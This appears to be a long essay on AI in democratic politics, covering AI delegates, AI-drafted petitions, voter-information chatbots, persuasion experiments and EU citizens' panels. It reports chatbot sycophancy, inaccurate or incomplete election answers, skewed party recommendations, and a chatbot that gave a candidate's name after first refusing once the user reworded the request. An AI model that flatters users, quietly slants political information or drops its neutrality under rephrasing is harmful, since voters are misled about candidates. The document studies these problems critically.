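A government could give everyone the same model, limit the length of messages and draw the speaking order by lot. That would make delegates more equal, but every citizen would depend on one supplier, and the opinions might become even more alike than Habermolt's. Gudiño and colleagues think a competitive market would protect people, because they could leave a company that manipulates its delegates. But in a market, people who can pay more get better delegates. For voting on fixed options, where persuasion doesn't matter, a choice of suppliers seems safe enough. But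 to negotiate as equals, citizens would probably need equal delegates, and somebody other than the government would have to inspect them.

### Whose mind changes?

Suppose a car owner opposes the night bus but would support it after talking with the cleaner for an hour. Should a perfect delegate vote as the owner would today, or as the owner would after that conversation?

If the car owner's delegate votes against the bus, the delegates' discussion can't change anything that depends on people changing their minds. If it votes for the bus, the car owner finds that their delegate has helped to pass something they oppose. The delegate may have correctly predicted how a conversation with the cleaner would affect the car owner, but the two never talked. The car owner hasn't seen the problem from the cleaner's side, and the cleaner hasn't had the experience of being listened to.

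Elected representatives face the same choice when a committee hearing changes their minds. But they then have to defend the change in public, which may persuade voters or lead them to vote the representative out. An AI delegate could similarly report the argument it expects would persuade its owner and ask whether it does. The car owner might well change their mind after reading it. This seems the best use of a delegate's report, although the car owner would be responding to a summary rather than talking with a neighbour.

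The experiment by Anthis and colleagues gives a first indication of how much people's own views change. They counted a shift of 10% of the budget from one priority to another as 10 points. On average, people's preferred budgets changed by 15.4 points when they joined the discussion and by 13.9 when a delegate joined it for them. The measure counts movement in any direction, so people who answered a little carelessly the second time would also seem to have changed their views. Without a group that answered twice and did nothing in between, we can't tell how much of the 13.9 points was a response to anybody's argument, so the small gap is only weak evidence that absent citizens change their minds almost as much as those who take part. *Habermolt* doesn't settle the question either, because its website can't distinguish a user who is correcting a mistake from one who has changed their mind.

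### Petitions without the doorsteps

AI can also take over the work of proposing laws. In many places, citizens can put a law on the ballot by collecting enough signatures. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, David Altman (2026) argues that AI will make this much cheaper and more frequent by drafting the text, finding likely supporters and tailoring the appeal to each one. Altman regards citizens' initiatives as "safety valves" that let people raise issues that parties ignore, but he fears that AI will turn them into a source of instability. He imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system writes a proposal for mass deportations and organises the collection of signatures in days instead of years. Invented supporters and a forged recording then help the proposal win 58% of the vote.

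Much of the wrong in this story is deception, which would be just as wrong if the campaign had taken ten years. An honest campaign would better test whether the lack of effort matters in itself. If a town requires 2,000 signatures, volunteers who each collect ten an evening would need 200 evenings in total. With AI, they could send every resident a truthful, well-targeted message and have the signatures within a week, all from people who really agree.

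One loss to the town is information about how much people care. Two hundred evenings of collecting signatures on doorsteps showed that some people cared a great deal, which a weekend of sending messages doesn't show. An instrumentalist can accept this and suggest raising the threshold to 6,000 signatures. But if personal delegates could sign for their owners, reaching any threshold would not show that anybody cared about the proposal or had even heard of it.

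Effort doesn't always give a political act more meaning. Some people will feel that it also gave the signatures part of their meaning, just as an apology means less if an assistant wrote it. But a vote doesn't mean more because the queue was long, and a rule that rewards effort favours people with free evenings. The cost of a lawyer to draft the proposal is only an obstacle, and a small residents' group that can avoid it by using an LLM is on a more equal footing with a large company.

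Knocking on doors is different because the effort is largely spent dealing with other citizens. A volunteer has to answer the car owner's objection, and may go home with doubts about the proposal. The volunteers also get to know each other, and may still be there a year later to check that the council kept its promises. Losing such groups is part of what Altman means when he warns that AI could weaken civil society. His remedies include labels on AI-made content, AI platforms run in the public interest, and independent audits. These would deal with the forged recording but wouldn't get people to knock on doors. A town that wanted to keep this contact between citizens could let AI draft the proposal and still require a person to ask for each signature.

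## Chatbots that inform voters

A citizen who asks a chatbot about the candidates and then fills in the ballot gives up much less than one who lets an AI delegate cast the vote. Lazar and Manuali recommend uses of this kind, which belong to the informal public sphere and leave the binding choice with citizens. The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 may have been the first US elections in which voters consulted chatbots this way in meaningful numbers, according to *Who should I vote for?* (2026), a New York Times story republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

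### What voters asked

In mid-October the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 American adults. About half of adults use chatbots, but only 8%, or roughly 20 million people, were using them for information about the elections, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). A local news report, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), reports that 76% of these users looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked something they had heard or read elsewhere, and 65% wanted to know about candidates' lives and careers. Forty per cent asked about registration, polling places or postal voting. The same share, about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. Only 427 people in the sample used chatbots for the elections, so each of the shares among them could be off by nearly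 six percentage points.

Most of the people asking had already chosen between the parties. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May poll in which 15% of registered voters expected to use chatbots for political information, but only 9% of those who hadn't yet picked a party for Congress did. Committed voters still have plenty to ask about, because American ballots can be very long. Robert Siebelink, a Californian Democrat whom The New York Times interviewed, faced 61 candidates for governor alone in the primary. But in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% of adults said they weren't comfortable using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for.

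### Right answers and missing ones

The States United Democracy Center, a nonpartisan organisation that supports state election officials, twice asked ChatGPT and Google AI common voter questions about registration, voting locations, election dates, postal voting, candidates and how officials count the results. *AI and Elections* (2026), its report on the tests, found that 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's contained a factual error in autumn 2025. By early 2026, both rates had fallen to zero.

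*AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean commentary, argues that missing answers are now a bigger problem than wrong ones. It reports that the second round included 402 answers from three states. None contained a mistake, which suggests that errors on these questions had become rare, probably below 1%. But Google had begun in early February to answer election questions with links alone, and its average answer shrank from about 225 words to about nine, which left little room for mistakes or explanations.

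Many of the accurate answers were also incomplete. The organisation's press release, *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* (2026), says that ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates for nearly 90% of questions about races for governor. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its answers, and Google AI in 55.6%. A voter who gets the wrong date may find out from a neighbour or a poster, but one who sees two names for a race with three candidates has no reason to look for the third, especially if they were using the chatbot to check what they had heard elsewhere.

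The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online extremism and disinformation, ran a stricter test in June 2026. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked the free versions of six chatbots 15 ordinary questions about voting in each of ten states, in English and in Spanish. They wrote a full answer to every question beforehand. They marked a chatbot's answer incomplete if its core was correct but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.

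Two more tests used different questions. The consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots in October for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results, which NPR first reported. Forum AI asked four chatbots about many news topics, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) gives Forum AI's figures for elections.

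| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| States United, autumn 2025 | Two systems, six states | 7–8% of answers had a factual error |
| States United, early 2026 | Two systems, three states | 0% had a factual error |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Six systems, ten states, in English | 12% wrong or outdated, 16% incomplete |
| Dewey Square, October 2026 | Seven systems, questions on how to vote | 13.9% wrong or outdated |
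| Forum AI, May 2026 | Four systems, election questions of many kinds | Nearly 36% had a factual error |

These results conflict less than they seem to. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states that had recently changed their rules or were fighting over them in court, where a model is most likely to repeat an old rule. They also asked each question only once and accessed most of the models through developer interfaces rather than the apps voters use, so they advise against reading much into small differences.

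Accuracy varied widely between chatbots. In their English test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave a full and accurate answer 89% of the time and Meta's Muse Spark 61%. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day. In the Dewey Square study, Claude was wrong or out of date on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the NPR report. If some current products rarely make these mistakes, developers can presumably fix the others too.

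The inequality between users may last longer. Across all six models, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones. Greenwood (2026), in *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed*, adds that cheaper models tended to give less complete answers. A Spanish speaker without a subscription has an equal vote but is more likely to arrive at the polls without the right document.

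### From "I can't help with that" to a name

AI companies say their chatbots should help voters decide without deciding for them. Anthropic says Claude should give people balanced answers about politics that help them "reach their own conclusions". OpenAI says it monitors ChatGPT for bias to keep it politically neutral. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a designer in West Virginia, spent hours discussing his ballot with ChatGPT. In one reply, ChatGPT wrote that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by criteria he chose.

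That distinction is hard to maintain. Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, sent Claude a photograph of her ballot and asked whom to vote for. Claude first refused. Taylor then asked for links to progressive groups, for strategic options, and how to stop a Republican from reaching the final round of the race for mayor. Claude then told her to vote for Karen Bass, the incumbent. Given Taylor's goal, this was partly a calculation about who could win. But Chris Johnson, a libertarian in Georgia, got a name when he asked which Republican candidate for governor was the most libertarian, a question on which libertarians could disagree.

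The results of tests of how readily chatbots recommend candidates therefore depend on the wording. When NPR pressed five chatbots just before the election, four produced lists of candidates to vote for. By contrast, NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study in which chatbots wouldn't endorse a candidate. These tests show what a chatbot can produce, but they don't measure how many of the voters who asked for suggestions were given a candidate's name.

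Voters in countries with many parties can already use voting advice applications to compare them. Millions of Germans use Wahl-O-Mat before an election, and the Dutch have StemWijzer. These applications ask users whether they agree with a list of statements and compare their answers with the parties'. In Wahl-O-Mat, a party gets two points for giving the same answer as the user, one if only one of them is neutral, and none for the opposite answer. Suppose a resident wants the night bus, opposes higher parking charges and wants a new school. Party X agrees about the bus and the school and is neutral on parking, so it scores 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 out of 6. Party Y agrees about parking and the school but opposes the bus, so it scores 4. If the resident gives parking double weight, both parties score 6 out of 8, and anyone can redo the sum to see why the result changed.

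LLMs can produce recommendations like those of a voting advice tool without doing the tool's calculation. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash could broadly replicate a tool like Wahl-O-Mat for German voters. But the model recommended the AfD, a far-right party, much more often than the study's benchmark did, and hardly ever recommended two left-wing parties, Die Linke and the BSW. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* reports that in Japan's February 2026 election, five models recommended the Communist Party when given left-leaning positions. The researchers attribute this to which sources the models could access. Danish researchers gave chatbots profiles of invented voters, built from real candidates' answers to a questionnaire. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), three parties came up disproportionately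 often, while some models never put the Conservatives, the Liberals or the Denmark Democrats first.

The Dutch data protection authority had similarly warned people before the national election of October 2025 not to use chatbots for voting advice. It tested four chatbots and found that 56% of their first choices were either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA. The Christian Democrats almost never came first, even for users whose answers matched that party's positions exactly.

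The favoured parties differ by country, and in Denmark they included a centrist one. So the common fault is more that models send too many people to a few parties than that they lean left or right. *Polistemics* (2026), a benchmark for models that explain party positions, points to one cause. In tests on the 2025 German and Dutch elections, models had particular trouble when the evidence about a party's position was inconclusive, and the errors differed by party and language. A Christian Democrat whose party takes careful middle positions may be harder for a model to recognise.

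### Learning, and feeling informed

Chatbots can teach people about politics. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025), Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found that up to 13% of eligible British voters had used conversational AI around the 2024 election for information relevant to their choice. They also ran randomised trials in which 2,858 people looked into political issues by either talking to a chatbot or searching the web. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount. This held across different issues, models and instructions to the models.

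People who would never have searched might gain more. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments by Semra Sevi and colleagues, who invited nearly 2,900 voters under 35 with no party allegiance to use a chatbot version of a voting advice application. The chatbot discussed the parties' positions on whatever issues each person cared about, and the researchers found large effects on knowledge.

These trials measured what people knew, not how informed they felt. Siebelink filled in his ballot with Claude in less than half an hour and called it "the most informed voting that I have ever done". He may be right, but he would feel the same way if Claude had left out the best candidate. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may pick out material that supports the way a voter was already leaning. "So you leave more confident, without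 necessarily learning more about the world." Batista offered this as a warning, and testing it would require measuring confidence and knowledge separately in the same people.

Batista thinks the cause is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Adam Johnson noticed it and called ChatGPT "a people pleaser". David Rand, who studies political persuasion at Cornell University, similarly says that chatbots tend to frame candidates from the voter's point of view. A libertarian and a socialist who ask about the same senator may therefore each read a true account and come away with different impressions.

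The chatbots handle plain falsehoods better than this might suggest. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked leading questions, such as how many non-citizens vote in Ohio without getting caught. Greenwood reports that 91% of the English answers rejected the false claim and only about 1% supported it. So a chatbot may correct a user's facts and still flatter their judgement by choosing which facts to mention. Single questions can't measure this well, because flattery probably builds up over a long conversation as the user reveals more about themselves. Researchers could invent voters with different politics, put the same questions about one candidate to a chatbot as each voter, and then ask readers who don't know which voter got which answer whether the answers describe the same person.

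Sycophancy matters less when a voter wants to find the candidate closest to their views, because the chatbot has to know those views to help. It becomes a problem when the voter wants to find out whether their views are sensible.

### When the facts do the persuading

A chatbot instructed to persuade instead pushes users towards views they don't hold. Two large experiments published in late 2025 show how well this can work. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 LLMs. The issues included tax, gender and relations with Vladimir Putin, according to The Spokesman-Review. The set-up that combined the most persuasive methods moved participants' agreement with a position by about 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

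Using larger models and tailoring messages to the individual increased persuasion less than many people had feared. Extra training in persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to give as much information as possible. But the team also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. A model that has to produce many facts for one side may run out of accurate ones, so this doesn't show that falsehoods persuade better than truths.

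In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues assigned more than 2,000 Americans to chatbots that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about one and a half points towards Trump. In terms of votes, Futurism's *Based Voters* puts the effect at about one participant in 21 for the pro-Harris chatbot and one in 35 for the pro-Trump chatbot. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters about ten points.

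These chatbots, too, persuaded mostly by giving facts and evidence, and they were much less persuasive in a version of the experiment where they couldn't use any. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. The team checked the claims with an AI tool, so bias in the tool could explain some of that difference.

As far as we know, nobody gives ordinary chatbots such instructions before they help voters with a ballot. But the experiments cast doubt on the assumption that informing voters is clearly separate from persuading them. A company could bias a chatbot toward one candidate without adding any opinions or falsehoods. The model would only need to mention that candidate's achievements first and describe the other's scandals at greater length, and a voter who checked each sentence would find no errors.

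### What a voter needs information for

Information could matter only because informed people make better choices and so get better governments. On this instrumental view, only accuracy and usefulness matter. Setting out the arguments on both sides is worthwhile if it improves voters' choices. A reliable recommendation would be better still, since it would save voters from having to read the arguments.

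An instrumentalist does have one reason to hesitate over recommendations. Suppose one of two candidates for mayor is clearly better, and each of 101 residents, judging independently, has a 60% chance of picking that candidate. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time, because most of the individual mistakes cancel out. If the residents all instead follow the same chatbot, which picks the better candidate 80% of the time, each resident is right more often, but the town is right only 80% of the time, because everybody makes the same mistakes. Real voters read the same newspapers and follow the same parties, so their mistakes cancel out much less, and the loss from following one chatbot would be smaller. It would still be safer for residents to use several chatbots with different faults, or to get only the facts from a chatbot and weigh them on their own.

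Information also matters because a vote is supposed to authorise somebody. As with a contract, voters have to understand what they are agreeing to and be able to recognise a breach later. So they need facts such as who is standing, what the office controls and what each candidate has promised. Voters who are shown only two of three candidates haven't rejected the third, because they didn't know about that candidate. An instrumentalist can say that the omission changed nothing if the missing candidate would have got 1% of the vote, but it still undermines the authorisation.

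Hearing arguments on both sides is less essential to authorisation. A client can knowingly sign a contract without having heard the best case against it, though hearing that case is often how people discover what a promise would commit them to. A signature given on a solicitor's recommendation also counts, because the solicitor works for the client and can explain the advice if asked. A chatbot's recommendation can come fairly close to this when it applies criteria that the voter chose and gives reasons the voter can check. Voters who remember only the candidate's name will have trouble holding the winner to account two years later, because they won't remember what they wanted the winner to do. Hidden persuasion is worse, since Lovett and Zuehl argue that people manipulated into their convictions are poor candidates for authorship of the result.

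Informing oneself is also part of the value of participation, and how much of that value remains when a voter uses a chatbot depends on which part of the work the voter still does. Rikki Powers, a Democrat in Baltimore, told The New York Times that researching a ballot used to take about 20 hours and took one hour with Claude. He lost little of value if Claude mostly replaced searching campaign websites, but quite a lot if it replaced comparing candidates and changing his mind. Powers did check some of the links to make sure he truly liked the candidates, which is a part of the work worth keeping.

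On this view, supplying facts takes nothing away from the voter. Setting out arguments on both sides is good if the voter then weighs them. Enríquez and colleagues draw this line between getting information and forming a judgement. A chatbot that recommends a choice does the weighing for the voter. Chris Johnson, who for years had worked out his own choices from a printed newspaper, got a name from ChatGPT and "felt a bit lazy for not doing more". He also doubted whether everything was correct, but he could have felt lazy even if the answer had been perfect.

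Using a chatbot doesn't always reduce how much thinking a voter does. Adam Johnson spent several hours with ChatGPT going through his principles, his exceptions to them and his views on immigration, which is more civic effort than most voters make. But whether or not a chatbot can be a real partner in such a conversation, Johnson's session exercised only one citizen's judgement, whereas a friend or relative would have had to think about the ballot too.

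A chatbot could serve all three purposes better by waiting until the voter has made a provisional choice before comparing the candidates against the voter's criteria. It could first list all the candidates and their positions, then ask the voter which issues matter most to them and what the strongest objection to their favourite is. Someone who wants a name in 30 seconds would find this irritating and might switch to another chatbot, which is an obstacle for a company that needs people to come back.

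### No worse than a newspaper?

People have always voted with help. They follow a party's or newspaper's endorsements, or ask a friend who reads about local politics, and hardly anyone thinks this makes their votes worthless. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, says we should compare using a chatbot with what voters would really have done without one. Few would have spent hours in the county clerk's office. Many would have guessed, left the minor contests blank or believed something on social media.

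This defence is largely convincing for factual questions. The British trials found a chatbot about as good as a web search, and a voter can check an election date on the state's website if the chatbot mentions it. But for recommendations, the comparison leaves out some differences.

One is scale. About 3% of American adults wanted suggestions on how to choose. If all of them voted after using chatbots tilted towards one candidate, and the tilt changed one vote in 21, as Lin and colleagues' pro-Harris chatbot did, about 1,500 people would switch in a state with a million voters. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin would move by about 3,000 votes, or 0.3 percentage points. That would decide only a very close race, and an ordinary chatbot's unintended slant is presumably weaker than deliberate persuasion. But if half of all voters asked chatbots how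 to choose, the same tilt would move the margin by nearly five points. Newspapers once reached that many people too, but a town with a conservative paper often had a liberal one as well, and readers knew which they were buying.

Influence is also harder to see in a chatbot than in a party's leaflet, which readers discount because it has the party's name on it. A chatbot's neutral tone gives them no such cue, and even its developers may not know which way it leans. Some of the influence comes from campaigns rather than developers. The study that NOTUS describes compared chatbots' answers about two Senate candidates in Georgia, Jon Ossoff and Mike Collins, and found that Ossoff's clear and well-annotated issue pages gave him an advantage in getting cited. Campaigns have started to publish more material in the formats that chatbots handle best, such as bullet points, so a chatbot's comparison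 of two candidates may partly reflect how their websites are designed.

Friends can have hidden biases too, and nobody audits them, but they have to live with the result and can expect to hear about it if their advice was bad. Newspapers and parties answer for their advice by giving it in public. A rival candidate can reply to a newspaper's endorsement the next morning, and readers can write in. But when a chatbot recommends the same candidate in a million private conversations, the rival never sees the argument and so can't answer it. This is a loss even if every recommendation was reasonable, because public advice gives citizens something to argue about with each other.

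Companies can also change the service without asking anyone, as Google did when it replaced its explanations with links. That may have been a responsible decision. But if a public broadcaster dropped its election guide nine months before a vote, its managers would have to explain why.

Independent testers could address some of this by asking chatbots the same questions throughout a campaign and publishing the answers, which would let a rival see how the chatbots describe the race. *Polistemics* notes that no standard audit of this kind exists yet. Voting advice applications offer a model for recommendations, since their statements, the parties' answers and the scoring rule are all public. A chatbot could explain the statements in plain language, translate them if needed, and discuss a party's reasons for as long as the voter likes. It could then leave the matching to the published scoring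 rule, so that a voter surprised by the result could work out which of their answers produced it.

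## European citizens' panels and the objection that deliberation is the wrong aim

Since late 2022, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has regularly paid for panels of about 150 randomly selected people, who meet for three weekends to discuss a policy it is preparing. These panels are citizens' assemblies, where people think about politics together, while a voter who consults a chatbot usually does so alone. Critics use the panels to show what can go wrong when officials combine deliberation with new technology. Some go further and argue that deliberation is the wrong thing for AI to support.

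### Three weekends on virtual worlds

In spring 2023 the European Commission held a panel on virtual worlds, shared 3D online spaces that technology companies were then promoting as the "metaverse". According to the Commission's *European Citizens’ Panel on Virtual Worlds* (2023), a polling company recruited the members, mostly by ringing random telephone numbers. About one person in 22 accepted. The organisers set quotas for country, age, gender, education and place of residence, and chose a third of the members from 16- to 25-year-olds, who make up about 11% of Europeans. Attendance fell from 139 at the first weekend to 127 at the last, when only 22 members had a primary education or less, against a target of 32.

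The Commission asked members how Europe should build virtual worlds that were "desirable and fair". At the first weekend, in Brussels, members tried out the technology at an exhibition and made collages of good and bad futures. The second weekend took place online. At the third, again in Brussels, twelve working groups drafted 23 recommendations, and each member rated every recommendation from 1 to 6 on an anonymous paper ballot. Training for teachers scored highest, at 5.5, and using AI to help police virtual worlds scored lowest, at 4.1. The other 21 scored between 4.8 and 5.4. Members rated each recommendation separately, so they never had to choose between two recommendations or say what they would give up to get one.

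For the online weekend, members steered avatars around a simulated Commission building on a platform called Hyperfair. Missions Publiques, the consultancy that helped to run the panel, reports in *Here's what happened when 150 citizens deliberated on and in the Metaverse* that 91% of members "enjoyed" the group work and 10% found the 3D setting a distraction. Some members in rural areas struggled to connect, which made access an important topic for the panel. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), who attended the panel, write in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* that the virtual building created obstacles for older and less technically confident members, and that nearly all the discussion took place by ordinary video call. The two accounts are compatible, since members could have enjoyed the weekend without discussing much.

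People rather than software did most of the language work. Almost 100 interpreters let members speak in their own languages, and facilitators recorded and sorted what the members said.

### From recommendations to policy

The European Commission called the members' voices "particularly relevant" in the strategy it published that July. The strategy lists five recommendations that its actions address: funding for virtual worlds; forums for companies, researchers and officials; teacher training; research on health; and making the EU a pioneer. Most of these are requests for governments to spend money or hold meetings.

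Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed all three weekends of the panel, argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that it gave a democratic appearance to a policy that already suited large technology companies. The Commission's question left no room to ask whether Europe should develop virtual worlds at all. The organisers played a promotional film by the carmaker Renault about its "industrial metaverse" and offered no critical view of it. Comedians answered members' questions alongside the experts. In the last working session, one member still had to ask what the metaverse was.

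Petit and Oleart also describe the recommendations as business-friendly, and say that only one mentioned binding legislation and only one mentioned penalties. The recommendations themselves are tougher than this description suggests. Members wanted a compulsory "gate" at the entrance to each virtual world, showing what data it collects. They also wanted a new legal act on personal data and sanctions against providers who break rules on anonymity. They wanted any AI that helped the police to be publicly owned, adding that "No private company can be in charge."

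The softening came afterwards. The European Commission's *Laying the Groundwork for Concrete Action* matches the recommendation for a compulsory gate with a project that is writing guidance and a code of conduct, and the recommendation for an international police force with an observatory at Europol, the EU's police agency, that tracks developments. The Commission can fairly answer that EU law already protects personal data. But it owes citizens an explanation when they ask for a rule and get a code of conduct, and this substitution supports Petit and Oleart's suspicion better than their own count does.

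### What later panels did with AI

At another 2023 panel, on studying and training abroad, organisers used the image generator DALL-E to create faces for imaginary people whom the policy might help. Oleart and Palomo Hernández noticed that several of the faces were women of colour, who were mostly missing from the panel itself. In 2024 the Belgian government, rather than the Commission, held a panel of 60 Belgians on AI. The organisers tried AI transcription in some groups, without success. More troublingly, Petit and Oleart report that the organisers changed the line-up of experts for the last weekend because they thought members had become too critical of AI.

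Translation has worked better. *Do Multilingual Citizens' Assemblies Work?* (Pope, 2026) describes a Commission panel on fairness between generations in autumn 2025. Twelve groups worked on the same English text, which software instantly translated into four other languages, while interpreters covered the rest aloud. The software did worse with less widely spoken languages. Interpreters still handled conversation, and one recalls a machine that turned "foot and mouth disease" into "football and infantry". Pope advises the pro-assembly group DemocracyNext but is frank about the panel's weaknesses. One of the panel's experts, Pieter Vanhuysse, was surprised that members spent so little time on pensions and the retirement age. The designers had deliberately limited expert input so that citizens could choose their own priorities.

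The Commission also runs online debates alongside its panels. The 2025 debate on the EU budget used automatic translation and produced more than 100 proposals, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission completes long term EU budget with Citizens’ Panel recommendations*. A planned use of AI is closer to formal decision-making. Mehr Demokratie's *Treating all generations fairly* explains that the Commission intends to use a "Futures Balance Tool" to analyse how new policies would affect young people. Officials would then have an AI estimate of a policy's effects on young people as well as young people's own opinions of it.

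### Politics without opponents

Oleart and Palomo Hernández call the enthusiasm for AI in citizens' assemblies "technosolutionism", a term they take from the writer Evgeny Morozov for the belief that technology can solve social problems. Supporters of using AI say that assemblies are too small, too slow and too hard to run in many languages, and that AI can fix this. Oleart and Palomo Hernández think these supporters misidentify what is wrong with assemblies.

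They first object that assemblies remove political conflict. Organisers steer members towards proposals that nearly everyone can support, so the hard choices drop out. A panel on fairness between generations that says little about pensions seems a good example. They also object that assemblies bypass parties, unions and social movements. Members take part as individuals, so once they go home nobody is left to press the Commission about the gate. Finally, they argue that talk of improving assemblies with AI distracts people from asking who owns the AI. The owners are a few large companies, which gain customers and a reputation for helping democracy.

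Petit and Oleart also cite the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who thinks assemblies require everyone else to defer blindly to a few people chosen by lot. "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many," Lafont writes. The European Commission's *Share your views and help shape EU policies* gives a total of 1,300 people in nine panels, or about one EU resident in 350,000. If the Commission held a new panel of 150 people every week, it would need more than 57,000 years to include everybody. If participation is valuable because it is part of a good life, most of it will have to happen outside these panels.

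### Publics that last

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han think research on AI and democracy focuses too much on deliberation and on sortition, the selection of people by lot. Both appeal to engineers because they seem to offer reasonable decisions without a struggle for power. But most people form their political views in groups, and enter politics because they care about a group or a cause. Democracy also depends on losers continuing to follow the rules. They do so if they expect to bargain again and perhaps win next time, an expectation that a panel can't give them if it breaks up after three weekends.

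Farrell and Han want researchers to study publics, a term they take from John Dewey. A public is a group of people who recognise that they share a problem and act together to solve it. One formed around the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but had to make room for patients and donors' families. The group took ten years to reach a compromise that most of them could accept, and not everyone was happy with it.

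Their other example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres, childcare providers and Black barbershops. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the coalition's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim groups and barbershops supported the ruling. The leaders had spent years in long, regular meetings working out how each group's interests depended on the others'. After difficult talks the coalition stayed together, and the following year it helped win a large package of social legislation in a state senate with a one-vote majority.

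If lasting publics matter most, researchers should ask different questions about AI:

- When a campaign uses AI to send each voter a different message, do its supporters still have anything in common?
- Could the Habermas Machine help a coalition like ISAIAH find what its members still agree on?
- Would an openly partisan assistant help a group more than a neutral one?
- Do the algorithms that select what people see online make rival groups less willing to share a political system?

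Researchers could test some of this, for example, by giving an AI assistant to half of a union's branches and checking a year later whether those branches had more active members than the others and had stayed more united during a dispute.

Much of Farrell and Han's case is instrumental, because it concerns stability and workable compromises. But lasting groups also serve non-instrumental values. If a council promises a night bus and then drops it, the hospital cleaners' union can object at the next meeting, but a citizens' panel that recommended the bus will have disbanded. The union gives its members some continuing control over officials and a chance to take part in politics for decades.

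### Deliberation outside the panel

The political theorist Jane Mansbridge and colleagues argue that we should judge deliberation across a whole political system, which includes parliaments, the media, campaign groups and everyday talk. A part of the system can contribute without being deliberative. A union's leaflet may be one-sided and its marchers may only shout, yet they can force a council to discuss cleaners it had ignored. On this view, someone can value deliberation highly and still think that panels deserve only a small share of the attention. Petit and Oleart are sympathetic to this view, and say they are criticising a minimal version of deliberative democracy rather than the whole idea.

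The contrast between deliberation and organised politics is also less sharp than it looks. ISAIAH's leaders in 2022 had to live with whatever they decided, gave each other reasons and were open to changing their minds, which is what deliberation means. Farrell and Han rightly stress that these leaders didn't set aside their interests, but also admit to exaggerating the contrast for clarity and accept that occasional panels can supplement organised politics.

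Organised groups also need information. A passengers' association can't challenge a bus budget that none of its members understands, and an LLM could explain it to them. It could also translate a union's draft demands for members who speak six languages and collect their objections before a vote. Lazar and Manuali recommend uses of this kind, since the informal public sphere they want LLMs to strengthen includes the groups that citizens form. The objection therefore has little force against their position, though it applies to the many projects that treat citizens as separate sources of opinions.

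Giving every group the same tool would not make groups equal. A property developer can also use an LLM to write objections, and has staff to follow them up. Help with paperwork also does not always strengthen a group. If a chatbot answers all of a new member's questions, that person may never call a long-standing member.

### Panels or LLMs?

If the Commission had run its 2023 panel with only pens and paper, the question would still have taken virtual worlds for granted, Renault could still have sent a speaker, and the members would still have gone home with no organisation behind them. Most of the objection therefore counts against panels rather than against using LLMs in them, and some of it counts only against badly run panels. Organisers can invite unions and campaigners to argue in front of the members, and governments can give the result more weight. British Columbia, for example, held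 a referendum on its assembly's proposal for a new voting system.

LLMs make it easier to bypass organised groups. A transport department that wants to know what night cleaners think may have to ask their union, which can ask for something in return. If a chatbot can interview 5,000 cleaners and summarise their answers by the end of the week, the department no longer needs the union for information, and the union loses some of its bargaining power. The cleaners might each feel heard but be less able to make the department act. But the chatbot could also reach agency cleaners whom the union had never recruited. To gain that wider reach without weakening the union, the department could give the union the full results and negotiate with it as before.

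The charge of technosolutionism seems weakest against translation. The language barrier between a Dane and a Portuguese is a technical problem, and solving it lets them disagree about political issues such as pensions. Oleart and Palomo Hernández accept that technology can serve democracy, and give worker-owned technologies as an example.

### Who should own the platform?

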